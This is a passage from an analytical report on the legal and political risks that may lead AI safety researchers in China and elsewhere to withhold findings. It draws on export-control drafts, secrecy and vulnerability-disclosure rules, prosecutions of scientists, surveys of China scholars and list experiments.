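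Two items in the draft revision of China's technology export catalogue are close to what safety researchers build. The draft would prohibit exports of AI-driven technology for generating and mutating malicious code, and restrict exports of AI-assisted technology for finding software vulnerabilities, according to a report by the state news agency Xinhua on the commerce ministry's explanation (谢 and 黄, 2026, *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*). A red team testing whether a model can carry out a cyberattack may well write software for both purposes.

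The ministry says it wants to keep such tools away from hostile groups and to keep AI under human control, aims that many safety researchers would share. Britain also controls exports of some intrusion software, so the London researcher can't send everything abroad either.

The draft excludes technology that has already entered the public domain through open-source release or academic papers. *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), in the Party-run newspaper Global Times, also reports this exclusion. The exclusion helps anyone who cites or discusses published safety work, but its effect on work awaiting publication is less clear, because an unpublished manuscript and the code behind it are not yet in the public domain. The registration rule applies to selling or licensing intellectual property, changes of ownership, and other cases that the ministry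 specifies. Emailing a manuscript to a co-author does not clearly fall under any of these.

The ministry promises automatic licences for open-source releases of AI technology, with approval more or less on filing, but exporters still have to tell the government about the release. The promise presumably doesn't cover prohibited technology, for which exporters can't get a licence at all. A researcher with a working tool for generating malicious code could therefore describe it in a paper with little difficulty, but might break the law by sharing it with foreign testers. Researchers abroad would then probably be unable to reproduce the most alarming results in such papers.

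Under existing regulations on technology trade, unlicensed export can lead to a fine of one to five times the illegal gains, or to prosecution in serious cases. Because the fine is based on gains, it matters little to academics who give code away for free. They have much more to fear from an exit ban without a time limit.

According to Global Times, the draft would also prohibit exports of core technology for large models trained on sensitive national data, and for AI agents that serve critical infrastructure, defence or core government work. Outsiders already have little chance of testing those systems. Most other models should remain available. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that the commerce ministry expects most AI technology to stay freely exportable, and that access through apps and programming interfaces is exempt.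 The headline of a brief in Concordia AI's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, describes the controls as "not the end of open weight".

Foreigners can test open-weight Chinese models themselves, so they could find a flaw even if Chinese testers kept quiet about it. But Reuters reported in July that officials had talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about possibly limiting overseas access to China's most advanced models. If the government limited access, the rest of the world would depend much more on what Chinese testers are willing to publish.

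### State secrets and work secrets

The revised Law on Guarding State Secrets mostly affects people who work with the government. It defines a state secret as a matter affecting national security and interests that officials have restricted, through a legal procedure, to certain people for a certain time. Science and technology is one of the fields the law lists. People with access to state secrets need approval to go abroad, and restrictions continue for a period after they leave the job.

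Article 64 extends protection to "work secrets". These are not state secrets, but matters that a government body or other organisation produces or obtains in its work and that would have some adverse effect if they leaked. The law leaves the details to separate measures, and "some adverse effect" could describe almost anything embarrassing. Suppose the Shanghai researcher sits on an expert panel and learns that a third of the models the regulator approved had failed an earlier test. That figure could easily be a work secret, so the researcher could not safely use it to argue that the approval process is weak.

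The people who know most about how China tests AI are therefore the least free to write about it. Officials and contractors in Britain also have duties of confidentiality, but they can more easily turn to a newspaper, a member of parliament or a court. Someone who tests a downloaded open-weight model at home has much less to fear from Article 64, because they have received nothing from the government.

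Leaking a work secret would normally be a disciplinary matter, but leaking a state secret can bring up to seven years in prison under Article 398 of the Criminal Law. Under Article 111, giving state secrets or "intelligence" to foreign organisations can bring up to life in prison, or death in the gravest cases. In 2001 the Supreme People's Court interpreted intelligence as information that concerns national security and interests and is not public, or should not be public under the relevant rules. Sharing information with a foreign organisation can therefore be legally risky even if the information isn't marked secret.

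In 2010 a Beijing court sentenced Xue Feng, an American geologist born in China, to eight years in prison for helping his employer, an American consultancy, buy a database of Chinese oil wells. The Associated Press reported that officials had classified the database only after the sale. The case is a poor guide to how a court would treat a safety paper, because it involved a commercial purchase rather than a publication. It does show that checking whether information is secret may not protect a person if officials classify it later.

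### Do the vulnerability rules cover AI models?

In 2021 the Cyberspace Administration, the industry ministry and the police ministry issued joint rules on security flaws in "network products", meaning hardware and software. A company must report a flaw in its product to the industry ministry within two days of learning of it. People who find flaws may not publish them before the company has a fix, unless they go through the company and the authorities. They may not exaggerate the danger or release tools made to exploit the flaw, and they may not give unpublished details to any foreign organisation or person other than the product's maker. During major national events they need police consent to publish any flaw.

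The rules clearly cover a bug in the program that runs a model, such as one that lets an attacker take over the server, but they may not cover a prompt that makes a model help with a cyberattack. They don't mention AI models, and they are written for products whose makers can fix a fault with an update. A company can retrain its model, but it can't recall the copies that people have already downloaded. A general finding, such as that a common training method teaches models to hide mistakes, should fall outside the rules because it doesn't concern a particular product.

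Chinese teams openly publish prompts that defeat models' safeguards, which suggests that officials do not interpret the rules broadly. If officials started to, the Shanghai researcher could still tell the developer about the flaw, but could not send the details to a British government institute while waiting for a fix. The London researcher might wait just as long before publishing, out of professional custom, but could warn anyone they thought it useful to tell in the meantime.

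The best-known penalty under this system was a mild one against a company. In November 2021, an engineer at Alibaba Cloud found Log4Shell, a severe flaw in a logging program used worldwide, and reported it to the American foundation that maintains the program, as security professionals are expected to do. That December, Chinese media reported that the industry ministry had suspended Alibaba Cloud from an information-sharing partnership for six months because the company had not promptly told the ministry about the flaw.

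A draft law against "online violence", released in July 2026, could also make it riskier to name a company. According to HRIC, the law would protect the reputations of organisations as well as people, and would apply to critics abroad. The group fears that a company or even a level of government could claim to be a victim. A developer might then complain that a red-team report had damaged its reputation, though the draft may change before it becomes law.

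### COVID-19 and the approval of papers

The best-documented Chinese restriction on a scientific topic concerns the origin of COVID-19. In April 2020 CNN reported on notices that Fudan University in Shanghai and the China University of Geosciences in Wuhan had posted online and then removed. Papers tracing the origin of the virus had to pass the university's academic committee, then the education ministry's science department, then a task force under the State Council before researchers could send them to a journal. Other papers on COVID-19 needed only the university's approval. A ministry employee confirmed to CNN that the directive was real and said it was an internal document that should not have become public.

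The Associated Press later obtained related documents and, in December 2020, reported on a March 2020 task force order that put the publication of COVID-19 research under central coordination. Under the order, people who published without permission and caused serious adverse social effects would be held accountable.

Papers on the origin of the virus needed approval from a much higher level than papers on topics such as treatments. The obvious difference is that the origin could determine whom the world blamed. Officials may partly have wanted to stop bad science, since weak papers about the virus were flooding the internet, but that would not explain why papers on its origin needed higher approval.

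The COVID-19 rule shows how quickly a technical subject can become sensitive. A few months earlier, a paper on the ancestry of bat coronaviruses would have interested few people outside virology. If a Chinese AI model caused a serious accident, Beijing could likewise require approval for papers about the cause. No such rule for AI safety papers is publicly known, but one could exist without outsiders knowing, since the COVID-19 rule came to light only because two universities put it on their websites.

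On 11 January 2020 the virologist Zhang Yongzhen's team in Shanghai released the first public genome of SARS-CoV-2 without permission, through a colleague in Australia. Laboratories around the world used it to develop tests and vaccines. On 12 January the local health authorities closed his laboratory for "rectification". In 2024 Zhang slept outside a laboratory from which his host institution was evicting his team. The institution said it was renovating for safety reasons and had offered other space, which Zhang said was unsuitable. The timing of the 2020 closure suggests a punishment, but the 2024 eviction may have been an ordinary dispute over a building.

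### Three critics of the government

Zhu Hengpeng was deputy director of the Institute of Economics at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, a leading state think tank. In September 2024 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the authorities had detained him that spring and removed him from his posts. According to the newspaper's sources, he had criticised the handling of the economy in a private WeChat group and made a remark that seemed to refer to Xi Jinping's mortality. The authorities had not announced any charge by then.

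If the account is right, even a private conversation among acquaintances can end a senior career. It's impossible to say whether Zhu's remarks about the economy would have been enough on their own. The alleged remark about Xi concerns the Party's leadership much more directly than a complaint about growth figures does, and Zhu may have faced other accusations that aren't public. His case is therefore weak evidence about what would happen to a professor who complained in a chat group that the government tests AI badly.

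Lao Dongyan, a professor of criminal law at Tsinghua University, is a better comparison because she criticises technology policy in public. In 2019 she wrote against a plan to use facial recognition in the Beijing subway. In 2020 she objected when her housing compound wanted to install it, and residents could still use other ways to get in. Her criticism became widely known in China, and she kept her job.

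In July 2024 the police ministry and the Cyberspace Administration published a draft plan for a national internet ID that people could use to prove their identity to websites and apps. On Weibo, Lao compared it to fitting everyone with a device to monitor what they do online. CNN reported that the post disappeared and Weibo suspended her from posting. Press reports do not mention her being dismissed or prosecuted. The government adopted the scheme in 2025, describing it as voluntary.

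The government had invited public comments on the draft, so Lao could have emailed the same criticism. This fits the idea that rulers may want information without wanting everyone to see it. It fits less well with King and colleagues' finding that censors left harsh criticism of policy online, although their data were from 2011, and a plan to identify internet users is close to the subject of censorship itself. Lao had also moved from criticising a subway operator and a housing compound to criticising two national authorities promoting their own plan, which is much riskier. But five years had passed and she had become more famous, either of which could also explain the harsher response.

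Xu Zhangrun, another law professor at Tsinghua, published an essay in 2018 attacking Xi's rule and calling for the return of presidential term limits. The university suspended him in 2019. In July 2020, after he had also blamed Xi for the handling of the epidemic, police held him for six days on an accusation of soliciting prostitutes, which his friends called absurd, and the university dismissed him. Lao lost only a post and the use of an account after attacking a policy rather than the leader. Two cases are a small sample, but the difference is what one would expect if officials draw the line at criticism of the Party's leadership.

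Chinese officials can also influence events abroad. Yang Fenggang, a sociologist of religion at Purdue University, was due to give a keynote speech at a US Catholic China Association conference in Houston in the summer of 2026. According to HRIC, Yang said the association's board chair told him in May that two officials had approached the chair in Shanghai and demanded that Yang be taken off the programme. The association withdrew the invitation. Religion is a far more sensitive topic than AI safety, but the same pressure would work on any organisation whose staff need to visit China.

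### Treason trials in Russia

Russian scientists have received much longer sentences for work that their colleagues say was open. Anatoly Maslov, Alexander Shiplyuk and Valery Zvegintsev worked at the Khristianovich Institute in Novosibirsk, which studies hypersonic flight (more than five times the speed of sound). The security service arrested them on treason charges in 2022 and 2023. In 2024 courts sentenced Maslov to 14 years in prison and Shiplyuk, the institute's director, to 15. Both men maintained their innocence.

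Reuters reported that investigators suspected Shiplyuk of handing over secrets at a conference in China in 2017, and that he said the material was freely available online. In May 2023 colleagues at the institute published an open letter defending all three men. They wrote that the men were accused over ordinary scientific work such as conference talks, journal articles and international projects, and that the institute's own experts had checked the material and found no restricted information. The colleagues said they no longer understood how to do their jobs, because any article or talk could lead to a treason charge, and warned that the cases were driving young people away from the field.

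A Kremlin spokesman called the accusations very serious and left the matter to the security services. The trials were closed, so outsiders can't check whether the prosecutors had evidence that the colleagues didn't know about. But the signatories took a risk by signing the letter, and they knew the work in detail. If they are right, official clearance for a paper did not protect its author once another part of the state disagreed.

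Dmitry Kolker, a laser physicist in Novosibirsk, had terminal cancer when security officers took him from a clinic in the summer of 2022 and flew him to a prison in Moscow. He died two days later. His family said that the accusation concerned lectures he had given in China, that the security service had approved their content, and that an agent had travelled with him.

Most AI safety research is further from weapons than research on hypersonic flight, which has obvious military uses. The closest parallel would be a paper measuring how well a model can help with cyberattacks, particularly if it were presented to foreigners. Russia is not publicly known to have prosecuted anyone for frontier AI safety research.

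### Iran and the Gulf

Iran has also treated an ordinary research method as evidence of spying. In January 2018 the Revolutionary Guards, a military force with its own intelligence service, arrested members of a wildlife foundation who had used automatic cameras to study the endangered Asiatic cheetah. One of them, the sociologist Kavous Seyed-Emami, died in custody within weeks. The authorities called it suicide, which his family disputes. A committee appointed by the president found no evidence that the others were spies, but, as in Novosibirsk, approval from one part of the state gave little protection against another. Courts later sentenced them to between four and ten years in prison, and the last four were released in 2024.

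An Iranian court sentenced Ahmadreza Djalali, a Swedish-Iranian specialist in disaster medicine, to death in 2017 on charges of spying for Israel. He has said that Iranian intelligence targeted him because he refused to spy for it in Europe. If so, his case shows the risk that foreign ties can pose to researchers, rather than the risk of publishing.

The known cases from the Gulf monarchies mostly concern politics. In 2017 the United Arab Emirates sentenced the economist Nasser bin Ghaith to ten years in prison, largely over critical posts on Twitter. In 2018 it arrested Matthew Hedges, a British doctoral student who had been interviewing people about the country's security policy, sentenced him to life in prison for spying, and pardoned him days later. In 2022 a Saudi court sentenced Salma al-Shehab, a doctoral student at the University of Leeds, to 34 years for tweets in support of activists.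 Later rulings cut the sentence, and she left prison in 2025.

No case involving frontier AI safety is publicly known in Iran or the Gulf. The United Arab Emirates has large AI ambitions and employs many foreign researchers, whose right to live there generally depends on their jobs. An employer that dislikes a researcher's paper can decline to renew their contract, and a researcher who then moves to Singapore will not appear on any list of persecuted scientists.

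### Estimating the odds

Documented cases are good evidence of which penalties are possible. They show that a Chinese academic can lose a laboratory, an account, a job or their freedom, and that a Russian one can spend 14 years in prison. They are much weaker evidence of how likely each penalty is. Journalists write about professors who are detained and rarely about the far larger number who publish mild criticism without being punished, which makes punishment look more common than it is. The cases also understate repression, because families keep quiet in the hope of lenient treatment, universities refuse promotions without giving a reason, and people who never speak out are not punished at all.

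The absence of known AI safety cases also offers only limited reassurance. Suppose 300 people in China (an invented number) have published on frontier AI safety and none is known to have been punished for it. If each had run an independent 1% risk, there would still be a 5% chance that nobody was punished (0.99³⁰⁰). If only half of all punishments became public, a 2% risk would give the same 5% chance of no known cases. The record therefore makes it unlikely that the authorities routinely punish this research in its present form. But a risk of one in a thousand would produce no cases 74% of the time, and in the earlier example that chance of prison was enough to keep the Shanghai researcher quiet.

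Even that calculation covers only the papers people chose to publish. If researchers have removed sentences about the regulator, the clean record shows that the remaining sentences are fairly safe, but the risk of publishing the removed ones is still unknown. Surveys and interviews could show what researchers believe about that risk and whether stories like Zhu's frighten them.

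## Surveys and interviews of scholars

The most useful survey would anonymously ask a few hundred AI researchers in China which findings they have held back and why. No such survey is easy to find, at least in English, and it would be hard to convince respondents that answering was safe. Researchers have instead surveyed people who study China from abroad, most of them social scientists. These scholars work on subjects that the Chinese government watches closely, but it can't easily arrest them where they live. Their answers are therefore better evidence of how fear changes research than of how afraid AI researchers in China are.

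### People who study China from abroad

In spring 2018 the American political scientists Sheena Chestnut Greitens and Rory Truex emailed a survey to 1,967 social scientists who study China and work outside the mainland, mostly in the West. According to Inside Higher Ed, 562 of them (28.6%) completed it. About 9% said that in the past ten years the Chinese authorities had "invited them to tea", a euphemism for questioning or a warning. Archives had refused access to 26% of those who do archival research. About 5% reported trouble getting a visa, and 14 people reported temporary detention or physical intimidation.

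Many respondents worried even though they had not had such trouble themselves. Although 67% considered their research at least somewhat sensitive, 57% had had none of the 13 bad experiences that Greitens and Truex asked about, and 68% had never heard directly from the government that their work was sensitive. Officials more often contacted a Chinese colleague or friend about the research (12%) than warned the researcher directly (9%). Such indirect warnings are vague, which suits officials who, as Link believes, want to keep people guessing. They also remind researchers that their Chinese colleagues and friends could suffer.

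Seiwert and Kinzelbach (2023), in *Spukt ein autokratisches Gespenst in der Chinaforschung?* ("Is an autocratic ghost haunting China research?"), put similar questions to members of two associations of China scholars in German-speaking countries. They received 87 responses in April and May 2022, but couldn't calculate a response rate because they didn't know how many people belonged to both associations.

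Ito, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Research Constraints and Scholarly Response*, adapted the American questionnaire for Japan. In March 2025 they reached 574 scholars in the humanities and social sciences, and 362 (63.1%) gave valid responses. Of these, 27.1% had met at least one obstacle in their research, such as a closed archive or officials who approached their Chinese contacts. Censorship or a requirement for prior approval had affected 21.8% when presenting or publishing in China.

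| | Greitens and Truex | Seiwert and Kinzelbach | Ito and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year of survey | 2018 | 2022 | 2025 |
| Responses | 562 | 87 | 362 |
| Response rate | 28.6% | Unknown | 63.1% |
| Described a project in different words | 48.9% | 37.9% | 16.6% |
| Changed a project's focus or method | 23.7% | 17.2% | 13.8% |
| Dropped a project or publication | 15.5% | Just under 10% | 10.5% |

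In all three surveys, rewording is the most common of these responses and dropping a project the least common. Readers don't necessarily lose information when a researcher rewords a project's description. For example, a researcher might tell a Chinese host that a project is about "model reliability" and then publish a paper in English about loss of control. Readers lose more when a researcher changes a project's focus, and this is harder to detect than a missing paper because the researcher still publishes something.

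Few projects seem to disappear altogether. If each scholar in the 15.5% had dropped one project in ten, and all scholars had started the same number, the field would have lost less than 2% of its projects to fear. The earlier example, in which an exposed researcher reports a flaw only one time in ten, would be far too pessimistic for these scholars, though it may still be right for a researcher in Shanghai.

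Ordinary academic pressures also seem to shape the work of scholars abroad more than pressure from Beijing does. In the 2018 survey, 20% called political pressure from China very important for their research and publications, compared with 41% for disciplinary pressures such as tenure and promotion, and 35% for funding. A foreign scholar who has never written about a sensitive topic may have chosen other topics to get funding.

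Requests to change research or teaching for political reasons often come from colleagues rather than officials. In the German-language survey, 31 of the 87 respondents said they had received such a request, most often from a colleague in China. Fourteen complied at least partly, and three ended the collaboration.

### Disciplines and publicised detentions

The risk varies a lot by subject. In Japan, 19.7% of scholars in political science and law told Ito and colleagues that someone from the Chinese government or Party had directly called their research politically sensitive. In economics, business and public policy the figure was only 8.3%, but 13.9% of scholars in those fields reported serious threats such as interrogation, detention or pressure, one of the highest rates. Among historians, 22.5% had been refused access to archives or other materials and 26.2% had experienced censorship.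 Scholars of literature and philosophy reported much less trouble.

The paper's explanation for the economists is that many of them do interviews and local fieldwork, which bring them to officials' attention. Across the whole sample, scholars who did fieldwork were significantly more likely to report incidents.

This suggests that technical AI safety research is safer to do than most of the research in these surveys. Someone can test an open-weight model without interviewing a village official or asking an archivist for a file, so in that respect the work is more like literary studies than anthropology. A researcher who wants to know how the national regulator tests models is more like a political scientist, because the best evidence is what officials know and keep in their files. If the comparison holds, more governance critique than technical work should be missing from the public record.

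But the boundaries of what scholars can safely discuss change. Respondents in Japan reported warnings about the environment, poverty and feminism, as well as the more predictable subjects of Taiwan and the military. Several economists were also worried about an official campaign to promote a bright future for the Chinese economy. Officials have similar hopes for AI, so even a purely technical result showing how unreliable Chinese models are could be unwelcome.

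Between 2013 and 2024, Japanese media reported several cases of scholars from Japanese institutions who were detained or went missing after going to China. Ito and colleagues asked respondents whether these cases had influenced their own work. Of the respondents, 32% said the cases had affected their choice of topic at least to some degree, 29% their methods, and 27% where and how they published. Only 3% had experienced a physical threat or temporary detention, so at least 29% were influenced by the cases in choosing topics without having experienced anything similar.

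This is good evidence that cautionary tales change what scholars do, though it relies on scholars knowing why they changed their plans. It doesn't show that they overreacted, since the detentions were some evidence of the risk. For AI safety, it suggests that one well-publicised arrest could change the work of hundreds of researchers who had never met the person arrested.

Publicised punishments can also provoke defiance. In March 2021 China imposed sanctions on ten people and four institutions in Europe, including a Berlin think tank that studies China. A year later, 13 of the 87 respondents to the German-language survey said they had become more careful in public, while 11 said they now criticised China more openly. Open criticism is less risky for people in Germany than for people in Shanghai.

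Supervisors also pass caution on to their students. In Japan, 43.2% of those who supervised graduate students had encouraged them to consider political sensitivity when choosing a topic, or to reconsider a topic because of it. The share was 58.3% in sociology and anthropology, 55.6% in political science and law, and 24.1% even in literature. Some supervisors adjusted their advice according to whether a Chinese student planned to return home.

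A student whose supervisor steers them away from AI regulation and towards model compression may never form the view that a later survey would ask about. Surveys of established scholars will therefore tend to miss views lost in this way.

### Who answers and who doesn't

More than 1,400 of the people Greitens and Truex invited did not complete the survey, and they may differ from the 562 who did. If the nonrespondents were half as likely to have dropped a project, the true share would be about 10% instead of 15.5%. If they were twice as likely, it would be about 27%.

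It isn't clear whether these surveys understate or overstate how often scholars run into trouble. Frightened people may avoid a questionnaire about Chinese repression, even a confidential one. Seiwert and Kinzelbach expect people with bad experiences to be overrepresented in their own sample, because they want to talk about those experiences and can do so anonymously. Ito and colleagues raise the same possibility. Their survey had the highest known response rate and found less trouble of most kinds than Greitens and Truex's 2018 survey, as one would expect if people with bad experiences are the most eager to answer. However, a quarter of Ito and colleagues' respondents study literature or philosophy, while Greitens and Truex surveyed social scientists, so the mix of subjects could explain the difference just as well.

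Scholars who answer a survey may still underreport their own self-censorship. In the 2018 survey, 68% agreed that self-censorship was a problem in the field. In the German-language survey, 46% agreed, but only 16.1% said that they deliberately left certain terms or content out of publications or talks. Both of the German-language figures can be accurate, since a habit of one scholar in six can be a problem for the whole field. But a respondent who is ashamed of the habit has a reason to deny it. One participant wrote that many colleagues don't admit their self-censorship even to themselves, and that this would distort the results.

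The 46% may also be too low because Seiwert and Kinzelbach suspect that some respondents answered tactically. German-speaking China scholars were arguing bitterly at the time about whether their field was too soft on Beijing. A third of the sample named public criticism in this debate as one of the biggest challenges for the field, more than named danger to their contacts in China. Fear of colleagues can therefore also silence scholars, and it has little to do with living under an authoritarian government.

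Respondents with more at stake in China held back more. Nine of the 34 who feared they might not get a visa in future left out terms or content, compared with five of the other 53. Six of the 24 with family or other close ties in China also did so. The numbers are so small that a few different answers would remove much of the gap, but it is in the direction the theory predicts.

None of these surveys covers the people with the most to lose. Truex writes in *Researching China in Hard Times* that he and Greitens left out scholars in mainland China because the subject is sensitive, and that social scientists there face significantly heavier barriers. Chinese citizens made up only 3.4% of the German-language sample. Truex also doubts that the 2018 results still hold, because the pandemic interrupted fieldwork and new security rules have made collecting data riskier.

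### Interviews with scholars inside China

Interviews can reach people who would not fill in a questionnaire. The political scientists Ning Leng and Elizabeth Plantan combined in-depth interviews with an analysis of more than 5,000 publications by scholars at American and Chinese universities. According to idw's *Disappearing Research* (2025), an announcement of a talk by Leng, the study aims to find out how state censorship leads to self-censorship in Chinese universities and how that affects social science. Ito and colleagues cite the study as evidence that Party oversight, cautious publishers and signals from peers all contribute to self-censorship among scholars in China.

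A Party office might ask the Shanghai researcher about a planned talk, a journal editor might want the paragraph about the regulator removed, or a friend might ask whether that paragraph is worth including. Only the first involves an official, so a survey question about government interference would miss the other two, even if one of them led the researcher to cut the paragraph.

Interviews are good for finding such routes, but people who agree to talk about censorship are not a random sample, so the study's publication counts are better suited to measuring how common the routes are.

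Jiang interviewed ten professors in mainland China, Hong Kong and Macau about student informants, who report on what their teachers say. The sample is too small to represent Chinese academia, but the interviewees work under the system, and Jiang presents interviewing them as a response to the lack of evidence about such scholars. A lecturer who expects a student to report a remark about the government's AI rules has reason to be careful in class as well as in print.

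Sometimes a scholar publishes work and someone else restricts access to it. For *Conditions of Academic Journal Censorship Complicity and Resistance in China*, Cooper interviewed twelve Asia scholars and twelve people in publishing about pressure from Chinese regulators on Western publishers. Since 2017, publishers have increasingly had to choose between restricting politically sensitive content and risking their access to the Chinese market. An article they restrict in China stays available in London, so international assessors can still use it as evidence even though it is missing from Chinese debate.

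The closest work on a technological subject is *Navigating Through The Fog* (Ollier-Malaterre, Szwajnoch and colleagues, 2025), in which six scholars reflect on their research into topics such as China's digital surveillance and censorship. They describe poor access to reliable information, concern for the safety of participants and researchers, and the difficulty of working amid geopolitical tension. Among AI safety researchers, those who study a model's political filters probably have the most similar experience.

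### What AI researchers say they worry about

Surveys of AI researchers have mostly covered their views of the technology, not whether they feel free to express them. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan et al., 2026) analyses 4,260 responses to a survey for which 99,516 people who had written AI papers were invited in the summer of 2024. The paper gives a response rate of 7.6%. Of the 3,765 people who named the country where they worked, 8%, or about 300, said China. That could be a useful sample, but the paper doesn't break its results down by country, and the questionnaire was available only in English.

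The answers suggest that researchers' silence may have causes other than fear. When O'Donovan and colleagues asked respondents what one thing worried them most about AI, only 3.4% named existential risk and 4.0% named alignment and control. The most common answer was malicious use, at 10.6%. Regulation, whether too much, too little or badly designed, was the main worry of 4.0%. Most respondents worked outside China and could have said what they liked. If Chinese researchers have similar priorities, few of them would write about loss of control or criticise regulators even if it were completely safe to do so.

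However, the question asked for a single greatest worry, so a researcher who feared both fraud and loss of control had to choose one. Opinions may also have shifted since 2024, as AI systems have become far more capable.

*AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), an interview study, gives a more direct hint about opinion in China. An intelligence explosion is a rapid growth in AI capabilities as AI systems help to build better ones. A professor from China had raised the idea on Weibo and said that people there thought it impossible or years away. The professor added that Chinese AI companies care about applications and making money. Several participants from Germany and Britain reported similar scepticism, so such views can apparently arise without censorship.

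One professor's impression is weak evidence, and the study describes its international comparisons as speculative. Still, the anecdote suggests that a Chinese academic can raise an extreme AI risk on a large, censored platform and face disagreement rather than police action. It doesn't show what would happen if the same professor blamed the government for ignoring the risk.

Students at China's top universities also seem optimistic. For *Survey*, an article published by the Jamestown Foundation, an American think tank, Corvino and Li (2024) questioned 510 students at Tsinghua and 518 at Peking University. About 80% agreed that AI would do more good than harm. Students aren't AI researchers, and praising a technology that the state promotes is the safe answer. But researchers elsewhere are optimistic too. O'Donovan and colleagues found that 87% of those they surveyed thought AI's benefits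 outweighed or balanced its risks. The questions differ, but the Chinese figure doesn't look so high that only fear could explain it.

Analysing experts' public statements can't fill the gap, because it misses opinions they have decided not to express. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024) compiled such statements and found that experts in both countries seem to share an understanding of some concrete safety and security problems, which is useful for finding common ground.

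A survey technique called a list experiment could avoid some of these problems. Researchers would give half the respondents a list of four harmless statements, such as "I have reviewed a paper this year", and the other half the same list plus "I have left a safety finding out of a paper for political reasons". Respondents would report only how many of the statements are true of them. If the averages were 2.0 and 2.2, about 20% of the second group would have left out a finding, but nobody could tell which people. The technique needs a large sample, and it would help only if respondents trusted that taking part was safe.

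### Scientists of Chinese descent in the United States

Technical researchers, too, can fear the authorities, in the US as well as in China. In 2018 the US Department of Justice launched the China Initiative to investigate economic espionage and technology transfer to China. It brought more than 20 cases against scientists of Chinese descent, most of which ended in acquittals or hung juries, according to Physics World's *Survey finds a third of Chinese scientists in the US feel unwelcome*. The department ended the initiative in early 2022.

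*Caught in the crossfire* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2023) studied its effects by surveying more than 1,300 academic scientists of Chinese descent in the United States and tracing researchers' moves through the affiliations on more than 200 million scientific papers. Of those surveyed, 61% had considered leaving the country and 45% avoided applying for federal grants, according to a brief by Stanford SCCEI, a research centre on China's economy. Truex reports that 65% were worried about collaborating with institutions in China.

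Records of where scientists worked give some support to what they said. Departures of China-born scientists from the United States rose by 75% after the programme began, and two-thirds of those who left went to China. Departures were already rising before 2018, and better jobs in China could explain part of the increase, so the programme may not have caused all of it.

These results weaken the idea that technical fields are immune to political pressure. A chemist who never writes about politics may still avoid a grant or a co-author if prosecutors seem to treat ordinary contacts as suspicious. The prosecutions also took place in a democracy with independent courts. Defendants who win in court can still lose years of work, and the acquittals evidently did not remove the fear.

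This makes it harder to learn about AI safety in China from people who have left. A Chinese-born researcher in California may avoid criticising Beijing because they fear for their parents in Shanghai, and may avoid describing a friendly collaboration with a laboratory there because they fear US investigators. If the researcher says very little about either subject, an interviewer can't easily tell which fear is the reason.

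### Caution that protects other people

Many scholars object to the word self-censorship because it suggests cowardice. Inside Higher Ed reports that respondents to the 2018 survey described discretion as an ethical duty, since their Chinese contacts could suffer most from sensitive research. They also distinguished changing a conclusion from declining to criticise the government in public, especially on a subject outside their expertise. Truex argues in The China Project's *Is there really an epidemic of self-censorship among China scholars?* that using the word blames the victims and that people should call it censorship instead.

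The German Marshall Fund's *The Other Political Correctness* draws on more than 100 interviews at American universities. It describes self-censorship about China as worryingly common and some academics as too eager to please Beijing or too afraid of offending it. Truex considers it false and damaging to accuse the whole field of cowardice. But most respondents to his own survey called self-censorship a problem, so the disagreement is partly about motives.

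The case for caution is strongest when the speaker is safe but other people are not. One respondent to the German-language survey considered the risk of a statement acceptable for a scholar living in Germany, but pointed out that it could harm friends or colleagues in China. Another called protecting colleagues human care, not self-censorship. The Asian Studies Association of Australia's *Censorship and Sinology in the Era of Chinese Neo-Authoritarianism* likewise describes a duty of care to participants and collaborators, and argues that no single standard can fit every scholar's situation.

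However, Seiwert and Kinzelbach argue that self-censorship hinders research even when it is ethically understandable, and they want scholars to debate more openly about when it is justified. The harm depends largely on what the scholar leaves out. In Japan, 24.9% of respondents had avoided naming Chinese collaborators or sources in their publications. Leaving out names protects people and can leave the findings intact, though it makes them harder for others to check. Leaving out a finding also protects people, but readers then can't check it at all.

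Concern for colleagues can also lead researchers in free countries to omit what their Chinese co-authors cannot safely say. Suppose a researcher in London and one in Shanghai write a paper together about a flaw in an AI model. The London researcher could safely add that the Chinese regulator approved the model without testing for the flaw, but the Shanghai co-author could be punished for that sentence, so a decent colleague would leave it out. Assessors who then look to British papers for independent confirmation may find the same omission and mistake it for independent agreement.

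## Experiments and counts of publications

A survey can only find the self-censorship that people are willing to report. To find the rest, researchers can ask questions in a way that keeps each person's answer secret, or count what scholars publish.

### List experiments

The list experiment described earlier can also show how much people exaggerate their support when asked directly. Suppose a polling company randomly assigns 1,000 people to a list of three harmless statements and another 1,000 to the same list plus "I support the leader". If the first group agrees with 1.60 statements on average and the second with 2.25, the difference means that about 65% of people support the leader. If 94% say they do when asked directly, about 29% of respondents are exaggerating.

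The method protects people only if their totals don't reveal their view of the leader. Someone in the second group who answers "zero" shows that they don't support the leader, so designers choose the harmless statements so that hardly anyone would reject all of them.

List experiments are also imprecise, because variation in people's responses to the harmless statements adds noise. In this example, the margin of error would be about 8 percentage points (assuming a standard deviation of 0.9), compared with 1 point for the direct question. With only 300 AI researchers, it would be about 20 points. If a fifth of them had left out a safety finding for political reasons, the estimate could easily fall anywhere from 0% to 40%.

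Robinson and Tannenberg (2018), in *Self-Censorship in Authoritarian States*, report four list experiments from an online survey in China. Support for the regime was 16 to 22 percentage points higher in direct answers than in the list experiments, depending on the question.

Nicholson and Huang (2022), in *Making the List*, reach a more reassuring conclusion. They surveyed 1,602 people online in spring 2018, soon after China removed the limit on presidential terms. Two further online surveys, in June and November 2020, each covered about 2,000 people and found much more exaggeration.

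| Survey | Opinion | Direct question | List experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nicholson and Huang, 2018 | Trusts the central government | 90.4% | 76.7% |
| Nicholson and Huang, 2018 | Trusts the local government | 72.3% | 67.0% |
| Nicholson and Huang, 2018 | Supports removing the term limit | 59.6% | 37.0% |
| Two surveys, 2020 | Supports Xi Jinping's leadership | About 94% | 65–70% |
| Two surveys, 2020 | Thinks China's system of government is best | 85–89% | Just over 50% |

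In the 2020 surveys, only 8% of people who said they wouldn't protest against the government gave fear as the reason. In the list experiments, nearly 40% of respondents indicated that fear of repression kept them from protesting.

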